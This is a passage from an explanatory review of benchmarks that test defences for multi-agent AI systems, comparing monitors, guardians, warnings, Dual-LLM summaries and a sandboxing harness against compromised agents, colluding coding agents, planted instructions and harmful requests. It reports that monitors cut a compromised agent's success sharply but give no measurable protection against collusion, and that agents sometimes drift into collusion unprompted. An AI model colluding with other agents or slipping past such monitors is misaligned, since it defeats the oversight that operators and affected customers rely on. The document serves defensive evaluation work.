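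| Defence | Harmful browser requests (Qwen3-235B, 100 tasks) | Requests for malware (GPT-4o, 160 tasks) | One compromised coding agent (GPT-5.4, 50 tasks) | Colluding coding agents (GPT-5.4, 50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 11.2% | 72% | 30% |
| Warning | 7% | 0% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 10% | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-LLM | 9% | 8.8% | 48% | 24% |

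The main finding is in the last two columns, which cover tests where several agents repair faults in the same body of code. The monitor and the guardian each cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points, but neither gave measurable protection against colluding agents. The comparison is well controlled because both attacks ran on the same 50 tasks with the same model.

The monitor may still have had an effect on collusion, despite "no measurable protection". The 95% interval for that effect runs from 14 points lower to 14 points higher. Since collusion succeeded in 30% of runs without a defence, the monitor might have prevented almost half of the successes, or made collusion more likely to succeed. Against the compromised agent, the interval is a reduction of 46 to 74 points. The two intervals don't overlap, so the monitor worked much better against the compromised agent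 than against collusion.

The warning had nearly the opposite strengths. It cut harmful browser requests from 36% to 7% but had no measurable effect on the compromised agent. A developer who tested only browser requests could choose the warning and remain exposed to a compromised agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest combining defences that have different weaknesses. ORBIT can run several defences at once, but their main comparison tested each one separately, so it doesn't show how well they work together.

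A fifth comparison provides little evidence about defences. Three-quarters of the agents in a task-allocation test colluded, but even without a defence they gained no measurable advantage over the honest agents, so there was no measurable harm for a defence to prevent.

### What the defences cost in ordinary work

Dual-LLM was the only defence that detectably reduced performance on the ordinary coding tasks, lowering the share of software faults that the agents fixed by 9.2 percentage points (interval 4.5 to 14 points). Hagag and colleagues attribute this to the summaries, which leave out details that the acting model needs. The loss occurs on every task, whether or not there is an attack.

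The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 ordinary coding tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying another approach, and the share of faults they fixed didn't change measurably. The same rate of false alarms might do more harm in purchasing than in coding, because an agent can retry a file edit, but a wrongly blocked payment could make the filter company lose its Friday delivery.

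The tests measured the defences' effect on ordinary work less precisely than their effect on security. In the malware test, the guardian stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary coding tasks that the agents completed fell from 48% to 34%. With 50 tasks in each condition, chance could explain the difference. A simple calculation gives an interval from 33 points lower to 5 points higher, so the guardian could have no effect on ordinary work or reduce it greatly. A company that can't accept a 10-point drop would need a larger test to rule one out.

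### How far the results reach

ORBIT's attacks follow fixed templates, so the attacker doesn't study a defence and try again. Hagag and colleagues say the results therefore probably overstate how well the defences work. The warning also had an advantage in some tests because it told the agents what type of attack to expect, which a company would seldom know.

At least for this kind of coding task, these limitations cast more doubt on the 60-point reduction than on the failure against collusion. An attacker who adapted might succeed against the monitor in more than 12% of runs, so the reduction may not carry over to real use. But the fixed attack was enough to leave collusion at 30%, and an adaptive attack would be unlikely to do worse.

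The columns for different tasks aren't comparable, because Hagag and colleagues used the most vulnerable model for each. In the browser test, GPT-4o judged the runs without a defence and GPT-4.1 judged those with one. The change of judge could account for part of the drop of 26 points or more, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

The experiments also don't test planted instructions, the threat closest to the false account number. Dual-LLM exists mainly to keep instructions in outside material away from the model that acts, so its weak results against malware requests and compromised agents don't show how it would handle a poisoned data sheet. The experiments don't test any defence in customer service either, though that family most resembles a conversation between a supplier and a buyer.

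### Adding attacks and defences to a benchmark

ORBIT's code is public, and a developer can add an attack without changing the rest of the framework by writing three functions: one to carry out the attack, one to decide when it starts and one to check whether it succeeded. Fifty runs of the coding test with a monitor cost about $41, so even a small team can afford to test a new defence on it.

ACIArena applies a similar approach to six existing multi-agent systems, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, which An and colleagues rewrote so that one program can run them all. Developers can add a new system, attack or defence through a common interface. The benchmark has 28 attacks and 1,356 test cases. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, role description or messages, and are meant to redirect the system, spoil its work or extract private information.

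The ordinary tasks cover mathematics, coding, science and medicine. An and colleagues chose complex tasks that several agents could divide among themselves, because one honest agent can often complete a simple task alone, which hides the damage done by another. They assume that only one agent is malicious.

ACIArena also has a measure of spread, the Propagation Vulnerability Index:

PVI = Σ (Lᵢ / ΣL) × ASRᵢ

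Here Lᵢ is the number of steps from malicious agent i to the final answer, ΣL is the sum of these distances across all tested positions, and ASRᵢ is the attack's success rate from that position. If the attacker can control an agent one, two or three steps away, with success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, the index is (1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.40. Lowering the most distant agent's success rate by 10 points would reduce the index by 0.05, compared with about 0.017 for the nearest agent. The index therefore gives the most weight to stopping long-distance spread, although a company might care more about the nearest agent, whose attacks succeed most often.

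An and colleagues conclude that defences developed in simplified systems often fail in more realistic ones, and that narrowly targeted defences can create new weaknesses. Their own defence, ACI-Sentinel, is designed to keep the information a task needs instead of searching for suspicious messages. They tested on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, all old models by late 2026, so the size of these effects may differ in newer models.

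RiskLab is a framework for studying group behaviour such as collusion and conformity. A developer describes the agents, their connections, the protocol, the environment and the task in one file, and can change each independently. The framework lists 13 risks but has working detectors for only four. It has placeholders where others can add detectors for the remaining nine.

All three frameworks accept new parts, but a part written for one won't normally run in another. Yang and colleagues point out that benchmarks use different formats for tasks, records, attacks and scoring. Moving a part therefore requires an adapter, and someone has to check that the adapter hasn't changed the test.

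ORBIT counts an attack as successful if any agent fully carries out a harmful action, while ACIArena mainly scores the system's final answer. If an agent sent a customer's data to a stranger but the team still gave the user a correct answer, ORBIT would count the attack as successful, but a check of the answer alone could miss it. If a developer moved an attack from one framework to the other and kept its original scoring rule, the result wouldn't be comparable with the other results there. If the developer used the new framework's rule instead, the attack's success rate could change even though the agents behaved the same way.

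Defences can be harder to transfer to other systems than attacks. An attack may need only a place to insert text, but a detector that looks for unusual patterns of contact needs a record of who wrote to whom, and a checkpoint like Maris has to both read and control the messages. Neither defence can work in a benchmark that provides only final answers. The filter company also couldn't use such a detector on its supplier's internal agents, because it never receives their messages.

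### Strict rules or better judgement?

Developers can strengthen the software around the agents or the agents' own judgement. The argument for strict software is that a program that blocks access to a file does so every time, while a language model may refuse a dangerous request once and accept it the next time.

Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, built security controls into SHarD, a program that runs a coding agent. SHarD restricts which tools the agent can use, scans add-ons before installation, and runs the agent in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. The operating system enforces the sandbox. The agent can't remove it during a session, and any program the agent starts has the same limits. A company can give its developers all these controls with a single installation command.

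Gore ran 23 basic tests on SHarD and two commercial agents, Codex and Claude Code. SHarD reached an adjusted score of 100%, the same as the best commercial agent with added controls. The tests check whether each control works at all, not whether it withstands a skilled attacker, and they exclude communication between agents. Gore dropped filters for malicious text before the final tests because they caused too much overhead. The study therefore supports strictly limiting what an agent can do, but provides little evidence about controlling the messages agents send one another.

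ORBIT's results support more work on models' judgement. When single agents without defences received harmful browser requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none of 100, GPT-5.4 3%, Qwen3-235B 17% and Llama 70B 27%. The choice of model mattered more than any other factor in the study, although Hagag and colleagues base that comparison on a single scenario. A model with good judgement can also handle cases that no rule anticipated, such as a supplier whose explanation for a new bank account contradicts its previous message.

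But a model that usually refuses harmful requests from users can still do a lot of damage when an attacker writes its standing instructions. GPT-5.4 carried out 3% of harmful browser requests, while a compromised coding agent running on the same model succeeded in 72% of attempts. The tasks differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Both approaches can also miss harm that develops between agents. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that groups of agents sometimes drifted into conformity or collusion-like behaviour without being told to, and concluded that safeguards on individual agents couldn't prevent this on their own. For example, sandboxing two suppliers' agents separately wouldn't stop them from settling on the same high price. An and colleagues similarly recommend carefully designing the agents' roles and how they interact.

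Strict rules should come first where a company can state exactly what it allows and a mistake would be expensive. The filter company could set its payment software to reject any new bank account until an employee had phoned the supplier on a number already on file. That would stop the false payment however convincing the data sheet was, and whichever model the agents used. Such a rule can't be used to judge whether the supplier's substitute filters are good enough for the building, so the company would still need an agent with good judgement, or an employee, to evaluate the offer.
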